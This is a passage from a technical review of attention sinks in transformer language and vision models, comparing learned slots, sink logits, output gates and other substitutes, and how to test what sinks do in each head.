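They argue that sinks are more common than self-attention because they need smaller weights, which weight decay favours. In a simple case with 256 tokens whose vectors are all at right angles, the combined query-key matrix has a norm of 16κ for a sink and 256κ for self-attention, where κ sets how sharply the head attends. Sinks are not always better, since a token that attends to itself can receive a useful update that a feed-forward block would otherwise have to supply. A head that provides this update has a low sink weight but acts like a small feed-forward block.

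## What happens when a model is given a bias, an empty slot or a gate of its own?

Heads with ReLU attention can output zero without a sink, and in Ran-Milo's task they formed none. Researchers have run similar tests on language models by building a substitute for the sink into the architecture, training the model from scratch and checking whether a sink still forms. If none forms and the model predicts text as well as one without the substitute, the substitute probably does the sink's job. The sink has a different job under each of the three readings, so a substitute that can do only one of those jobs helps to tell the readings apart.

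The sink ratio also depends on ordinary training settings, so a fall in the ratio is not enough by itself to show that a bias, slot or gate has replaced the sink. Gu and colleagues trained a small model with a quarter of the usual learning rate for four times as many steps. The ratio fell from 18.18% to 6.29%, although the loss on held-out text improved from 3.73 to 3.67. The most informative experiments therefore compare substitutes that differ in only one respect.

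### A learned key and value

Sun and colleagues gave every head in GPT-2 an extra slot, with a learned key k′ and a learned value v′ that belong to no token. Every query can attend to the slot as if it were another position. If a is the weight on the slot and u is the head's average over the real tokens, the head's output is

a·v′ + (1 − a)·u.

They trained this model on about two billion tokens, along with a standard GPT-2 and a GPT-2 with a learned sink token at the start of every text. All three reached the same validation score. The standard model and the one with the sink token developed massive activations, while in the model with extra slots the largest activations grew only gradually from layer to layer. Most of that model's attention went to the slots, even in the first layer.

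Sun and colleagues call the slot an explicit attention bias and take the result as support for the bias reading. But the slot's formula has the same form as an ordinary sink's, so the slot can act as a no-op, a constant bias or a head switch. The experiment shows that a model can move the sink's function to dedicated parameters, but it doesn't show which of the three that function is.

Three other variants still developed massive activations. The first kept the slot but fixed both k′ and v′ at zero. The second had no slot and added a learned constant to each head's output, giving u + v′. The third added one learned entry to each query and key, which changes the logits without providing a slot. The second variant implements the bias reading most directly, so its massive activations count against that reading. This evidence is indirect, however, because Sun and colleagues report only the activations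 of these variants, and sinks can exist without massive activations.

### A key without a value

Gu and colleagues trained Llama-style models with about 60 million parameters (not counting embeddings) on five billion tokens, then measured the sinks. The table shows the share of heads with a sink on the added slot or token, and the share with one on the first token of the text.

| Addition to the model | Sink on the addition | Sink on the first token | Loss |
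|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 18.18% | 3.73 |
| Learned sink token | 74.12% | 0.00% | 3.72 |
| Learned key and value in each head | 72.76% | 0.04% | 3.72 |
| Learned key, value fixed at zero | 73.34% | 0.00% | 3.72 |
| Learned constant added to each head's output | – | 17.53% | 3.73 |

The last two rows distinguish between the readings. A slot that writes nothing replaces the sink completely, while a constant in the output leaves the sink almost unchanged. A learnable value brings no measurable benefit, since the loss is 3.72 with or without it. At this scale, then, the model needs somewhere to put attention but does not need the sink to add anything.

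About four times as many heads have a sink on the slot as have one on the first token in the standard model, possibly because the slot is empty from the start of training, whereas an ordinary first token has to acquire a distinctive key and a small value during training.

In another test, Gu and colleagues fixed the slot's value at a nonzero vector throughout training. When the vector had length 1 along a single coordinate, 70% of heads still had a sink on the slot. The share fell to 44% at length 5 and 1.5% at length 20, where 26% of heads again had a sink on the first token. Massive activations returned as well. Heads evidently attend less to a slot that writes a large vector, as the no-op reading predicts. But Gu and colleagues chose the vector's direction arbitrarily, so the result doesn't rule out that some other constant would be useful.

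One result suggests that values sometimes matter. When all heads in a layer shared one learned key and value, 56.61% of heads had a sink on the slot and 12.44% had one on the first token. When they shared a learned key whose value was fixed at zero, 68.31% had a sink on the slot and 0.23% had one on the first token. Training could have reduced the shared value to zero and matched the second result, so at least some heads may use a nonzero value. The loss was the same in both cases.

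Gu and colleagues also removed the need for a slot by using sigmoid attention, where each token's weight is σ(z_j). This weight doesn't depend on the other tokens, and the weights need not add up to 1. The researchers divided the weights by their sum afterwards to measure sinks, and found a sink ratio of 0.44%, with a loss of 3.70. When the model itself divided the weights by their sum during training, the ratio rose to 30.24%. In a model with one billion parameters, sigmoid attention without this division lowered the ratio from 45.11% to 2.46%, with a slightly higher loss (3.10 instead of 3.07). The sink therefore depends more on the requirement that weights add up to a fixed total than on the exponential function in softmax.

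### Why a constant logit is not a constant output

The simplest empty slot has no learned parameters. In 2023, Evan Miller proposed adding 1 to the denominator of the softmax, so token j receives the weight exp(z_j) / (1 + E), where E is the sum of exponentials over all real tokens. Since exp(0) = 1, adding 1 is equivalent to adding a slot with a logit of 0 and a value of zero. This is the first of Sun and colleagues' three variants. According to Fu and colleagues, OpenAI's gpt-oss models learn the slot's logit s, one number for each head, so token j receives the weight exp(z_j) / (exp(s) + E).

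Learning the slot's logit, s, makes the head much easier to turn off. Suppose 1,000 tokens have the same logit and the slot has to receive 97% of the attention. If s is fixed at 0, every token's logit has to fall to about −10.4, whereas a learned s can rise to about 10.4 while the tokens' logits stay at 0. The fixed logit may be why Miller's version did not prevent massive activations in GPT-2.

Both s and the constant v′ in the output are often called biases, but they have different effects. The slot has no value, so by the sigmoid identity the head's output is

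σ(log E − s)·u.

s is the same for every query, but log E varies because it measures how well the text matches the query. In the earlier example with a sink logit of 5, a single matching token raised this factor from 0.03 to 0.98. With a constant in the output, the head writes u + v′ whether or not anything matches, so the text always contributes at full strength.

A constant in the logits thus sets a threshold, and the factor would be constant only if log E were the same for every query. The learned key that Gu and colleagues used also lets the threshold vary with the query, because the slot's logit is then the dot product of k′ with the query. This difference explains why a learned key replaced the sink in their results and an output constant did not.

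Replacing the sink with a learned logit does not appear to harm the model. Fu and colleagues trained models of 0.6, 1 and 2 billion parameters with standard attention, with a learned sink logit and with an explicit gate. At 2 billion parameters, the average score on ten benchmarks was 45.46 with standard attention, 46.35 with the sink logit and 46.30 with the gate. The substitutes also scored higher at the two smaller sizes, by less than a point.

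### A gate on the head's output

A gate can reduce a head's output without using the softmax. Bondarenko and colleagues tried this in 2023 on BERT and a vision transformer, where it reduced the concentration of attention and the outliers. Qiu, Wang and colleagues tested it at a much larger scale in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025). They multiply the head's output by σ(xW), where x is the normalised residual stream vector at the querying position and W is a learned matrix. A factor near 0 brings the head's output close to zero. The gate can have one factor for the whole head or a separate factor for each entry of its output.

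Their main comparison used a model trained on 400 billion tokens, with 15 billion parameters, of which 2.54 billion are active for each token. The activation column gives the largest activation in each layer, averaged over layers.

| Gate | Average factor | Attention to first token | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.026 |
| One factor per entry | 0.116 | 4.8% | 94 | 5.761 |
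| One factor per head | 0.172 | 7.3% | 98 | 5.792 |
| One factor per entry, shared by all heads | 0.271 | 30.1% | 286 | 5.801 |
| One factor per entry of each value vector | 0.221 | 29.7% | 125 | 5.820 |
| Constant factors | 0.335 | 36.4% | 471 | 5.917 |
| One factor per entry, limited to 0.5–1 | 0.653 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.900 |

The gate in the last row responds to the input and belongs to a single head, like the most successful gate in the table, but its factor never falls below one half. It can't turn the head off, and the first token keeps almost all of its attention. A substitute for the sink apparently has to be able to bring the head's output close to zero, which supports the no-op reading of the off state. The shared gate shows that each head also needs its own factor, since one head may have to be off while another in the same layer is active.

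The improvements in perplexity are harder to interpret, because a gated model can predict text better for reasons unrelated to sinks. Qiu and colleagues attribute the improvements partly to the gate's nonlinearity, which lets the value and output matrices compute more than a single matrix could. Normalising each head's output without a gate also lowered perplexity, to 5.847.

Even a gate with constant factors lowered attention to the first token by about ten percentage points. Multiplying by a constant is a linear operation, which the output matrix could already perform, so this gate more likely helps by changing how training proceeds than by adding nonlinearity, which Qiu and colleagues suggest explains its benefit too.

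This kind of gate is now in use in large models. According to Fu and colleagues, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 all have it.

### Gates that respond to the input and gates that do not

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* has the clearest comparison. It varies what the gate can respond to, using the same seven-billion-parameter model and 100 billion training tokens as its normalisation experiments.

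| What the gate depends on | Factors | Sink ratio | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | – | 46.0% | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| Current residual stream vector | One per entry | 4.5% | 202 | 10.0 |
| Current residual stream vector | One per head | 6.4% | 186 | 10.1 |
| Current residual stream vector | One for all heads | 31.2% | 316 | 10.2 |
| Nothing (learned constants) | One per entry | 42.2% | 1,922 | 10.1 |
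| Nothing (learned constants) | One per head | 41.3% | 1,884 | 10.1 |
| Nothing (learned constants) | One for all heads | 44.3% | 1,797 | 10.2 |
| Position in the text | – | 41.1% | 1,755 | 10.1 |
| Embedding of the current token | – | 31.1% | 1,966 | 10.0 |

A constant gate can turn a head down permanently. If most sinks existed because some heads are useless on every input, constant gates should have replaced them, but the sink ratio fell by less than five percentage points. A gate that responds to the current vector, with a separate factor for each entry, removed about 90% of the sinks without raising perplexity. This is strong evidence for the switch reading, because the ability to turn a head up or down from one query to the next replaces the sink.

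The gate based on token embeddings, which receives the attending token but no information about the preceding text, removed about a third of the sinks. These sinks may belong to heads whose activity depends mainly on the current token, like the head in the Bigram-Backcopy model that is active only after certain characters. If so, the other sinks that the full gate removed depend on context. The position gate was no better than a constant one, so the sinks do not simply turn heads off at particular positions in the text.

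*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* counts a sink at any position in the first half of a 64-token input, so the sinks had not just moved from the first token to a neighbouring one. The count does not include sinks in the second half.

The gated models also bear on the bias reading, because a head writes almost nothing when its input-dependent gate closes and so cannot supply a default vector. Perplexity stayed the same, so a model of this size can do without such a vector from its heads, though it might still get a constant from elsewhere, such as the feed-forward blocks. The gated model also learned different weights, so its success does not establish that every sink in an ordinary Llama model writes nothing useful.

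### Training without short contexts

A substitute removes the sink by serving the same function. Another approach is to change the training task so that this function is no longer needed. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* did this by excluding early positions, where the model has little text to draw on, from the loss in some runs. The baseline computed the loss at every position from 1 to 4,096.

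| Positions that count in the loss | Sink ratio | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–256 | 42.1% | 5,411 | 12.4 |
| 1–1,024 | 46.3% | 4,442 | 10.6 |
| 1–4,096 | 46.0% | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| 1,024–4,096 | 13.0% | 38,470 | 10.1 |
| 1,024–5,120 | 8.0% | 42,365 | 10.1 |
| 2,048–4,096 | 1.2% | 7,193 | 10.6 |
| 2,048–6,144 | 5.8% | 30,634 | 10.0 |

Changing the maximum length made little difference, but leaving out short contexts lowered the ratio to between 1.2% and 13%. The smaller number of scored positions cannot explain the drop, because the runs on positions 1,024–5,120 and 2,048–6,144 scored about as many as the baseline. The paper observes that sink heads otherwise attend mostly to nearby tokens, and concludes that the first token helps them ignore distant text when only the local context is useful. It attributes the need for this to training on short contexts.

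The paper's sink ratios all come from 64-token inputs, but four of the models had never received a training signal at such early positions. The low ratios may therefore reflect how these models behave on unfamiliar input, and they do not show whether the same heads have sinks in long texts.

There is still some reason to take the low figures seriously. Suppose a sink receives half of the attention in a text with 2,047 other tokens, each with logit 0. Its logit is then log 2,047, or about 7.6. With only 63 other tokens, the same logit would give it 97% of the attention. So if these models had kept ordinary sinks for long texts, and the logits did not change much in short ones, the sinks should have looked stronger at 64 tokens. Measuring attention at training lengths would settle whether the models kept such sinks.

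In the model trained on positions 1,024–5,120, the largest activation was 42,365, about 11 times the baseline, yet only 8% of heads had a sink. The sandwich and DynamicTanh models, by contrast, had sinks with only modest activations.

Qiu and colleagues found that a model with gates lost less long-context performance than a standard one when its context was stretched beyond the training length. They first trained both models further on texts of 32,000 tokens. At that length, the two scored almost the same on RULER, a test of long-context skills (79.77 with gates and 79.50 without). Qiu and colleagues then stretched the context to 128,000 tokens with YaRN, which rescales the position encoding, and the gated model scored 58.82 while the standard one scored 31.65. They suggest that the standard model relies on its sinks to adjust attention and that the sinks do not adapt well to the rescaling.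 An explicit gate uses no position encoding, so the rescaling does not affect it directly.

### Scaling factors and experts

Two other papers use their own names for the sink's gating effect. An and colleagues compared three hypotheses about what sinks and massive activations contribute to a head: a fixed bias, a context-dependent bias, and a context-dependent scaling factor. They trained five GPT-2 models whose attention differs as follows, where u is the head's average over the real tokens.

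| Version | Head output | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Default | u | Nothing |
| Fixed bias | u + v′ | A constant |
| Context-aware bias | u + a·v′ | A fixed vector of varying strength |
| Learned key and value | (1 − a)·u + a·v′ | Varying bias and scaling together |
| Scaling factor | S(x)·u | Scaling alone |

The design separates two effects that an ordinary sink always combines. When a query puts more weight on the sink, the sink's contribution, a·v_s, grows and the other tokens' contribution, (1 − a)·u, shrinks. The context-aware bias keeps only the first effect, and the scaling factor keeps only the second. An and colleagues conclude that the phenomena act as implicit, context-aware scaling factors. They also note that sink tokens have short value vectors, which can add little bias to the output.

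Context-aware scaling is a broader claim than the switch reading. A head whose factor 1 − a varies only between 0.4 and 0.6 scales its output according to the context but never becomes dormant.

Fu and colleagues compare the attention layer to a mixture of experts, in which a layer contains many small feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router sets how much each one contributes for a given token. In their comparison, heads are the experts and 1 − a is the router's weight. The analogy is imperfect because a router normally saves computation by selecting a few experts before they run, whereas a head has to compute its attention before 1 − a is known.

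The comparison led them to measure how evenly models use their heads. They averaged 1 − a over all tokens for each head. A small group of heads had high averages, while many others stayed low. In a two-billion-parameter model, nearly the same heads were active on every dataset. Adding a training loss term that penalises this imbalance made activity more even and raised average benchmark scores by 0.15 to 1.40 points across nine combinations of model size and attention type.

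That consistency across datasets suggests that few heads switch by domain the way head 25 in Llama 2 7B appears to. It is weak evidence about switching by token, which an average over all tokens can hide. The average also ignores the length of u, so a head with a high score may still write very little.

The analogy also assumes that the sink value is negligible. Fu and colleagues call the performance drop in their zeroing test negligible. Their figures support this for Qwen3-14B, whose average over nine benchmarks fell from 66.91 to 65.90. But Qwen3-8B's average fell from 70.36 to 64.10, and its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 75.42 to 50.27.

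When Fu and colleagues zeroed the first token's value only in heads with an average sink weight above 0.75, the averages were 70.38 and 67.09, slightly higher than without any change, so the damage does not come from the heads with the strongest sinks. The no-op reading therefore fits strong sink heads in these models well. Some of the other heads in Qwen3-8B do depend on the first token's value, either as a constant or for information about that token, so the direct evidence against the bias reading is weaker than the paper's summary suggests.

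### Sinks that remain

In Qiu and colleagues' comparison, the gate on value vectors reduced the largest activation from 1,053 to 125 but left 29.7% of attention on the first token. This gate scales each token's value by a factor computed from that token's own vector, so the factor is the same for every later query. It can shrink the first token's value directly, which may remove one reason for massive activations. But it cannot turn the head off for one query and on for the next, so the head probably still relies on the sink for that.

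Gates may not work at every scale. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, trained four models with about one million parameters each, and gating did not have its published effect. Changing only the training objective removed almost all of the sink. These models are more than a thousand times smaller than Qiu and colleagues' smallest, so the results are weak evidence about large models. As in the context-length experiments, the sink depended on what the model had to predict as well as on its architecture. Rizwan and colleagues also note that Kimi K3, which has a one-million-token context window, has gates in its 24 global attention layers, but that no one has published sink measurements for it at that length.

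DeepSeek-V4 is a more serious exception. It has a learned sink logit, like gpt-oss, but Fu and colleagues report that its first token can still receive substantial attention. The sigmoid identity suggests a possible reason. If z_1 is the first token's logit and both sinks write almost nothing, the factor on the rest of the head is

σ(logsumexp of the other logits − log(exp(s) + exp(z_1))).

The two sinks together set the threshold log(exp(s) + exp(z_1)). The learned logit s is the same for every query, but the first token's logit z_1 depends on the query. With s = 5, the threshold is about 5.0 when z_1 is 0 and about 9.0 when z_1 is 9. The first token could raise the threshold for particular queries, which a single learned number cannot do. It might also supply a value that some heads use, as in Qwen3-8B. No published experiment distinguishes between these explanations. Either way, the weight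 on the learned slot alone understates how far such a head is turned down, and Fu and colleagues recommend adding the first token's weight to it.

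## Do all sinks do the same job?

Fu and colleagues' tests on Qwen3-8B suggest that attention to the same token can serve different functions in different heads, since only some heads needed the first token's value vector. An attention map cannot show this difference because it contains only attention weights.

Fesser and colleagues looked for such differences in vision transformers. These models usually add a class token to the image patches, and its final vector represents the whole image. The models have no causal mask, so any patch can gather information from the entire image and pass it to every other patch.

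### Null sinks and broadcast sinks

Fesser and colleagues distinguish two types of sink by the length of the value vector. A null sink's value vector is less than 0.2 times the usual length in the same head, so a query that attends to it receives almost nothing. A broadcast sink's value vector has roughly normal length, so every query that attends to it receives a similar, sizeable vector.

A broadcast also makes the matrix of the head's outputs close to rank one. If each query gives the sink at least 1 − ε of its attention, the output at position i differs from a_i·v_s, the sink's value vector scaled by its attention weight, by at most ε times the length of the longest value vector. When ε is small, every output is therefore close to a multiple of v_s. This low rank follows from concentrated attention and a sizeable value, so it adds little evidence beyond those two measurements.

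Each type of sink has an artificial task that produces it. The null task, described earlier, requires a single head to output zero for some queries. In a variant where Fesser and colleagues controlled the share of these queries, the sink formed fastest when the share was about half. It also formed when the required output was small but not zero.

In the broadcast task, a two-layer model receives 32 random vectors. The source is the vector that points furthest along a fixed direction, and the model has to add a rotated copy of it to every position. The source changes from input to input, so the model must find it each time. In the trained model, both layers put more than 92% of their attention on the source.

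Fesser and colleagues then replaced the source's value with its value from another input. In the second layer, this made the model distribute the other input's content, and the error against the output expected for that content fell from 1.914 to 0.230. The same replacement in the first layer lowered the error only to 1.868, so the first layer's value does not directly carry the content.

Setting the source's value to zero in the first layer raised the error on the original task from 0.048 to 4.37, while doing so in the second layer raised it to 3.07. This misleadingly made the first layer look more important, even though it does not carry the content directly. Zeroing a value shows that something depends on it, but not what it transmits.

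### Causal tests in trained vision models

Fesser and colleagues found null sinks mostly in the early and middle layers of the large vision model DINOv2-G, and broadcast sinks mostly in the deeper ones. They also changed the values and attention weights of sinks in pretrained vision transformers and measured how much the patches' final vectors changed.

| Intervention | Null sink | Broadcast sink |
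|---|---|---|
| Set the sink value to zero | Little change | Large change |
| Use the head's mean sink value | Little change | Fairly small change |
| Use a sink value from another image | Little change | Fairly small change |
| Use an ordinary token's value | Large change | Large change |
| Remove attention to the sink | Large change | Large change |

The null sinks behave as the no-op reading predicts, and as the sink did in the single-head task.

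The broadcast sinks behave as the bias reading predicts. Removing the sink's contribution changes the result, while replacing it with an average or with another image's value changes it much less. Fesser and colleagues conclude that in the heads they tested, the shared vector hardly depends on the image, although the word "broadcast" suggests a message about that particular image. In the artificial task, by contrast, substituting another input's value changed what the model distributed.

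This is the most direct evidence for the bias reading from any trained model discussed so far, because the intervention changes the sink value rather than massive activations. However, a change in the final vectors does not necessarily reduce accuracy, particularly if every patch shifts by the same amount. The test also does not vary the sink weight, so it does not show that a·v_s is the same for all queries.

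### What gates and registers change

If sinks serve two functions, a substitute for one should leave the other in place. Fesser and colleagues trained four versions of ViT-L, a vision transformer with 24 layers of 16 heads, for 50 epochs (passes through the training images). In one version, each head's output had the kind of gate that removes most sinks in language models.

Another model had a "global pathway", which computed one weighted average over all tokens in each layer and added it to every token through a gate. A training penalty discouraged the attention heads from writing a vector that all tokens share.

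Fesser and colleagues counted a head as having a sink on an image if at least 90% of its queries put at least half of their attention on the same token. The strict count in the table includes only heads where every query does this.

| Model | Null sinks per image | Broadcast sinks per image | Broadcast sinks, strict count | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 60.2% |
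| Gate | 0.00 | 3.80 | 1.56 | 61.0% |
| Global pathway and penalty | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 54.9% |
| Gate, global pathway and penalty | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.31 | 60.6% |

The gate removed the null sinks, as expected if it now turns heads off in their place. It also increased the number of broadcast sinks about fortyfold. Fesser and colleagues suggest that once a model has a direct way to suppress heads, it does more of its shared computation through broadcast sinks. Adding the global pathway and the penalty removed most of that increase.

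The rise in broadcast sinks is better supported than the fall in null sinks. Under the strict count, the standard model has at most 0.02 null sinks per image, so the gate has almost none to remove. The number of broadcast sinks rises under every threshold Fesser and colleagues tried. However, they trained only one model of each kind, and the two models with a global pathway also started training with much larger scaling factors on their attention and feed-forward outputs.

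The name "broadcast" may not fit all of the 3.80 sinks in the gated model. The classification uses the length of the sink's value vector, but the gate acts later, on the head's output. If the gate is closed, the head writes almost nothing, however long the value vector is. There is then less pressure during training to shrink the value vector, so some of these heads could be no-ops that the gate turns off. Measuring each head's output after the gate would show whether they are.

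Gated language models lose most of their sinks and show no comparable rise. But the gated vision model has only about four sinks per image among the 368 heads Fesser and colleagues examined, or about 1%. A rise that small could go unnoticed among the sinks that remain in a gated language model.

Another test uses registers, which are extra learned tokens that some vision transformers add to the image patches and discard at the end. Registers attract much of the attention that would otherwise go to patches. In 2024, Sun and colleagues fixed the registers at their average vectors, found almost no loss of accuracy, and concluded that registers act as biases.

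Fesser and colleagues have since found both types of sink among the registers of DINOv2-G. Most register sinks are null sinks, which have small values, and a smaller group are broadcast sinks, which have normal-sized values and nearly rank-one outputs. Sun and colleagues' test cannot separate the two, because fixing either type at its average has little effect. The test supports the claim that the registers are nearly constant, but for most of them the constant may be close to zero.

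### How much of this applies to language models

Fesser and colleagues did not test any language model, and the evidence from language models covers only parts of their comparison. Fu and colleagues' zeroing test suggests that the strongest sinks in Qwen3 are null sinks. The heads in Qwen3-8B that did need the first token's value could contain broadcast sinks. Testing this would also require replacing the value with its average in those heads, to see whether they need a constant or information about the token.

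*Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* gives a further hint that some sinks in language models are not null. It describes a classifier that detects false statements from how strongly tokens act as sinks. The classifier receives only attention weights, yet it relies mostly on sinks with long value vectors. This shows that such sinks exist and that their strength correlates with errors, but it does not show that they transmit a constant or a message.

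The causal mask also limits the comparison, because the first token cannot collect information about the text the way a patch can about the image. A later sink can collect information from all the tokens before it and pass it to those after it, so a broadcast that depends on the input is more likely there.

### Sinks at other positions

Sinks beyond the first token are common at delimiters, such as full stops and line breaks in Llama 2 7B. In NLLB-200, a translation model for about 200 languages, *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) found sinks on punctuation and on the tags that name a language. Sinks in that model depend on the kind of token rather than its position. The language tags may not count as sinks, though, because they can carry information the model needs, and heavy attention to a useful token is not a sink in the sense used here.

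Diffusion language models, which refine a whole text over many steps, have no causal mask, and their sinks can move from one token to another between steps. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) found that the current sink always has the smallest norm, and treats this as the same behaviour as in ordinary language models. This fits the no-op reading, since the function stays the same when a different token becomes the sink.

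Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, describe sinks that appear only partway through the network. In DeepSeek's 14-billion-parameter reasoning model built on Qwen, the first three tokens become sinks in the early layers. Other tokens, such as those at positions 1,120 and 2,768 of one text, behave normally until layer 22. The feed-forward block in that layer then turns their vectors towards the first token's vector and makes them very long, while the tokens' keys and values become short.

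These secondary sinks last 2 to 22 layers, and those with longer vectors last longer and attract more attention. They are mostly uninformative tokens such as line breaks, commas and single digits. The changes that produce them begin before layer 22. When Wong and colleagues replaced a future sink's vector in an earlier layer with the average vector of ordinary tokens, the sink often failed to form. Later replacements prevented sinks more often.

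Wong and colleagues found secondary sinks in most of the larger Qwen models they tested but in none of the Llama 3.1 or Code Llama models. Training on mathematics greatly increases their number, from 7 in Qwen2 7B to 68,709 in Qwen2-Math 7B on the same 30 texts. Wong and colleagues suggest that these sinks support reasoning. The counts give this mixed support, since DeepSeek's 14B reasoning model had 75 secondary sinks, fewer than the 87 in the original Qwen2.5 14B. How the sinks affect the model's answers has not been established.

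Most of these results fit the no-op reading, because the secondary sinks have value vectors with small norms, like the first token's. However, the search method favours this outcome. After an initial look at attention weights, Wong and colleagues identified sinks by requiring a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the first token's vector. This method could miss a sink that carried information of its own, because its vector would point in a more distinct direction.

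Secondary sinks also affect how one measures switching. In DeepSeek's 14B model, attention to the first token is weakest in the middle layers, where the secondary sinks appear. Some of the attention that leaves the first token may therefore go to the secondary sinks, so a head can stay dormant even when its attention to the first token drops.

### Sinks that mark the tokens attending to them

Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features*, propose that sinks can label groups of tokens, which a null sink could not do. In their "catch, tag, release" mechanism, a sink attracts the attention of a group of tokens and adds the same vector, the tag, to each of them. Later layers use the tag to identify the tokens in the group.

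They illustrate it with a two-layer model that has to average the numbers after a separator. Each token has a vector with two entries, one for the number and one for the tag. A number x starts as (x, −1) and the separator as (0, −s), with s large. With s = 10 and numbers between −1 and 1, the model works as follows:

1. In the first layer, the logit is the dot product of two tokens' vectors. For a number after the separator, the logit is 10 for the separator and at most 2 for any other number, so nearly all its attention goes to the separator.
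2. The values keep only the tag entry, with its sign reversed. The separator's value is (0, 10), and each number's value is (0, 1). A number after the separator therefore ends up with a tag of about −1 + 10 = 9. A number before it cannot attend to it and ends up with −1 + 1 = 0. The separator attends to itself and ends up with about −10 + 10 = 0.
3. In the second layer, take the logit to be the product of two tags. For the last number, this is about 9 × 9 = 81 for every number after the separator and about 0 for everything else. Attention spreads almost evenly over the numbers after the separator, and the output is close to their average. It becomes exact as s grows.

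Here the sink value v_s is large and fixed, but the attention weight a on the sink is close to 1 for tokens after the separator and 0 for tokens before it. This difference encodes whether a token comes before or after the separator. Such a head contradicts the no-op reading, and it also contradicts the strict bias reading because a·v_s varies across queries. The switch reading would apply in reverse, since the head contributes useful information when it attends to the sink.

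Zhang and colleagues say that simple tasks such as averaging require this mechanism, but their theorem shows only that a model with these particular weights can perform the task. Unlike Ran-Milo's theorem, it does not rule out other solutions.

Most of the evidence from trained models comes from Phi-3 Medium, an open Microsoft model. In one early head, each token attends to one of two sinks. Zhang and colleagues projected the head's outputs onto the directions in which they vary most, converted the results into colours, and found that the tokens grouped by sink. Similar groups appeared in the residual stream at layer 17.

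Such a plot shows little about how large the tag is. If each token attends almost entirely to one of two sinks, its output is close to one of two values, and rescaling the colours makes even a tiny difference between them visible. The groups at layer 17 could also come from other information that tokens in the same part of a text share. A stronger test would be to swap the two sink values and check whether later layers then process the tokens as members of the other group.

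Zhang and colleagues did intervene on the weights, comparing three methods of removing half of them. OATS preserves the parts of the attention matrices that produce sinks, while Wanda and SparseGPT do not. The three compressed models scored similarly on MMLU when the prompt contained no worked examples, but the OATS model did better than the other two as the number of examples rose to five. This fits the idea that tags help separate one example from the next. But the methods also change many other weights, so the loss of sinks may not explain the difference in scores.

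A later version of the paper, *Attention Sinks*, reports that a simple classifier can read information from the tags, such as whether a statement is true. Tags that carry such information are very different from a constant bias, although a classifier can also find information that the model never uses. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the earlier readings describe the sink at the first token, and that tagging describes sinks that appear later and depend on the text.

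### Sinks as a limit on mixing

Barbero and colleagues ask why a model would benefit from sinks. Each attention layer replaces part of a token's vector with an average over other tokens. Repeated averaging makes the vectors more alike, and in a simplified network with only attention, the differences between them shrink exponentially with depth. A sink slows this down because attention to the sink does not mix ordinary tokens with one another.

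Barbero and colleagues prove a bound on how much a small change to one token can affect another token's final vector. The bound is a sum over all the paths the change can take through the layers, and each path's contribution is proportional to the product of the attention weights along it. If a sink takes 90% of the attention at every step and shrinks the other weights to a tenth of their former size, a path that passes between ordinary tokens three times contributes a thousandth as much as it would without the sink.

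To test the idea, Barbero and colleagues changed one word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, for example "greatest" to "best", and tracked the effect on the other tokens. Without the start marker, the change spread much further and attention became smoother. But removing the marker may also have broken the model in other ways. In small models they trained with the marker always first, leaving it out raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. Small models trained without a fixed marker formed a sink on whatever token came first.

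The account predicts stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. In the Llama 3.1 family, 46% of heads in the 8-billion-parameter model have an average sink weight above 0.8, compared with 73% at 70 billion and 78% at 405 billion. Small models had almost no sinks when trained on texts of 128 tokens, but many when trained on longer texts.

The context-length experiments in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* fit this account less well. Training its much larger models on longer texts hardly raised the sink ratio, and sinks became rare when only long contexts counted in the loss, even though mixing should do the most harm there. The test inputs were short, which weakens this objection but does not remove it.

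In *What Are You Sinking?*, Ruscio et al. (2025) explain sinks as reference points that give the model a stable coordinate system. They find that the type of reference point depends on how the model encodes position. This explanation does not decide between the readings either, because a reference point could have a negligible value or a constant one.

Barbero and colleagues' account explains why a small factor 1 − a is useful, but it doesn't determine the sink value. They favour a small value and call the result an approximate no-op. But a constant value would limit mixing just as well because, as Fesser and colleagues prove, adding exactly the same vector to every token leaves the differences between tokens unchanged. The account is also consistent with the switch reading, since a head that moves information on only a few queries mixes less than one that does so on every query.

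## How can one tell which reading holds for a given head?

One model can contain both heads that get nothing from the sink and heads that depend on its value vector, so a researcher has to test each head separately. The researcher can measure every quantity in the equation for a head's output, a·v_s + (1 − a)·u, during an ordinary run of the model, and then use interventions to find which of them the model depends on.

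### Measurements on the unmodified model

The texts must be varied enough to make the head active somewhere. Head 25 in Llama 2 7B, which appears to switch by domain, would look permanently dormant on Wikipedia alone. On a mixed collection, the researcher records three quantities:

1. The sink weight a at every query, with its spread within each text and between texts. Fast attention software often does not return the weights, but Fu and colleagues point out that it does return the logsumexp of the logits. If L is the logsumexp over all tokens, including the sink, then a = exp(z_s − L).
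2. The sink value after the output matrix, compared with other tokens' values in the same head. Fesser and colleagues count a length ratio of at most 0.2 as null and one of at least 0.5 as broadcast, and leave anything in between unclassified.
3. The length of the head's output at each query, divided by the average for all heads in the layer. Raw lengths are hard to compare. In Llama 3.2 3B, according to Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, a value vector of length 1.0 can be the longest in the first layer and the shortest in the last.

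If several tokens act as sinks, a is their combined weight. Fu and colleagues identify sinks by high attention weight and short value vectors. This works for estimating how active a head is, but it would bias a test between the readings because it excludes any sink with a sizeable value vector.

If a head's sink weight stays near 1 on all the texts tested, the head is not acting as a switch on those texts. A wide spread of sink weights is necessary for switching but does not prove it, since the model may not use the head's output when the sink weight is low.

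### Four interventions

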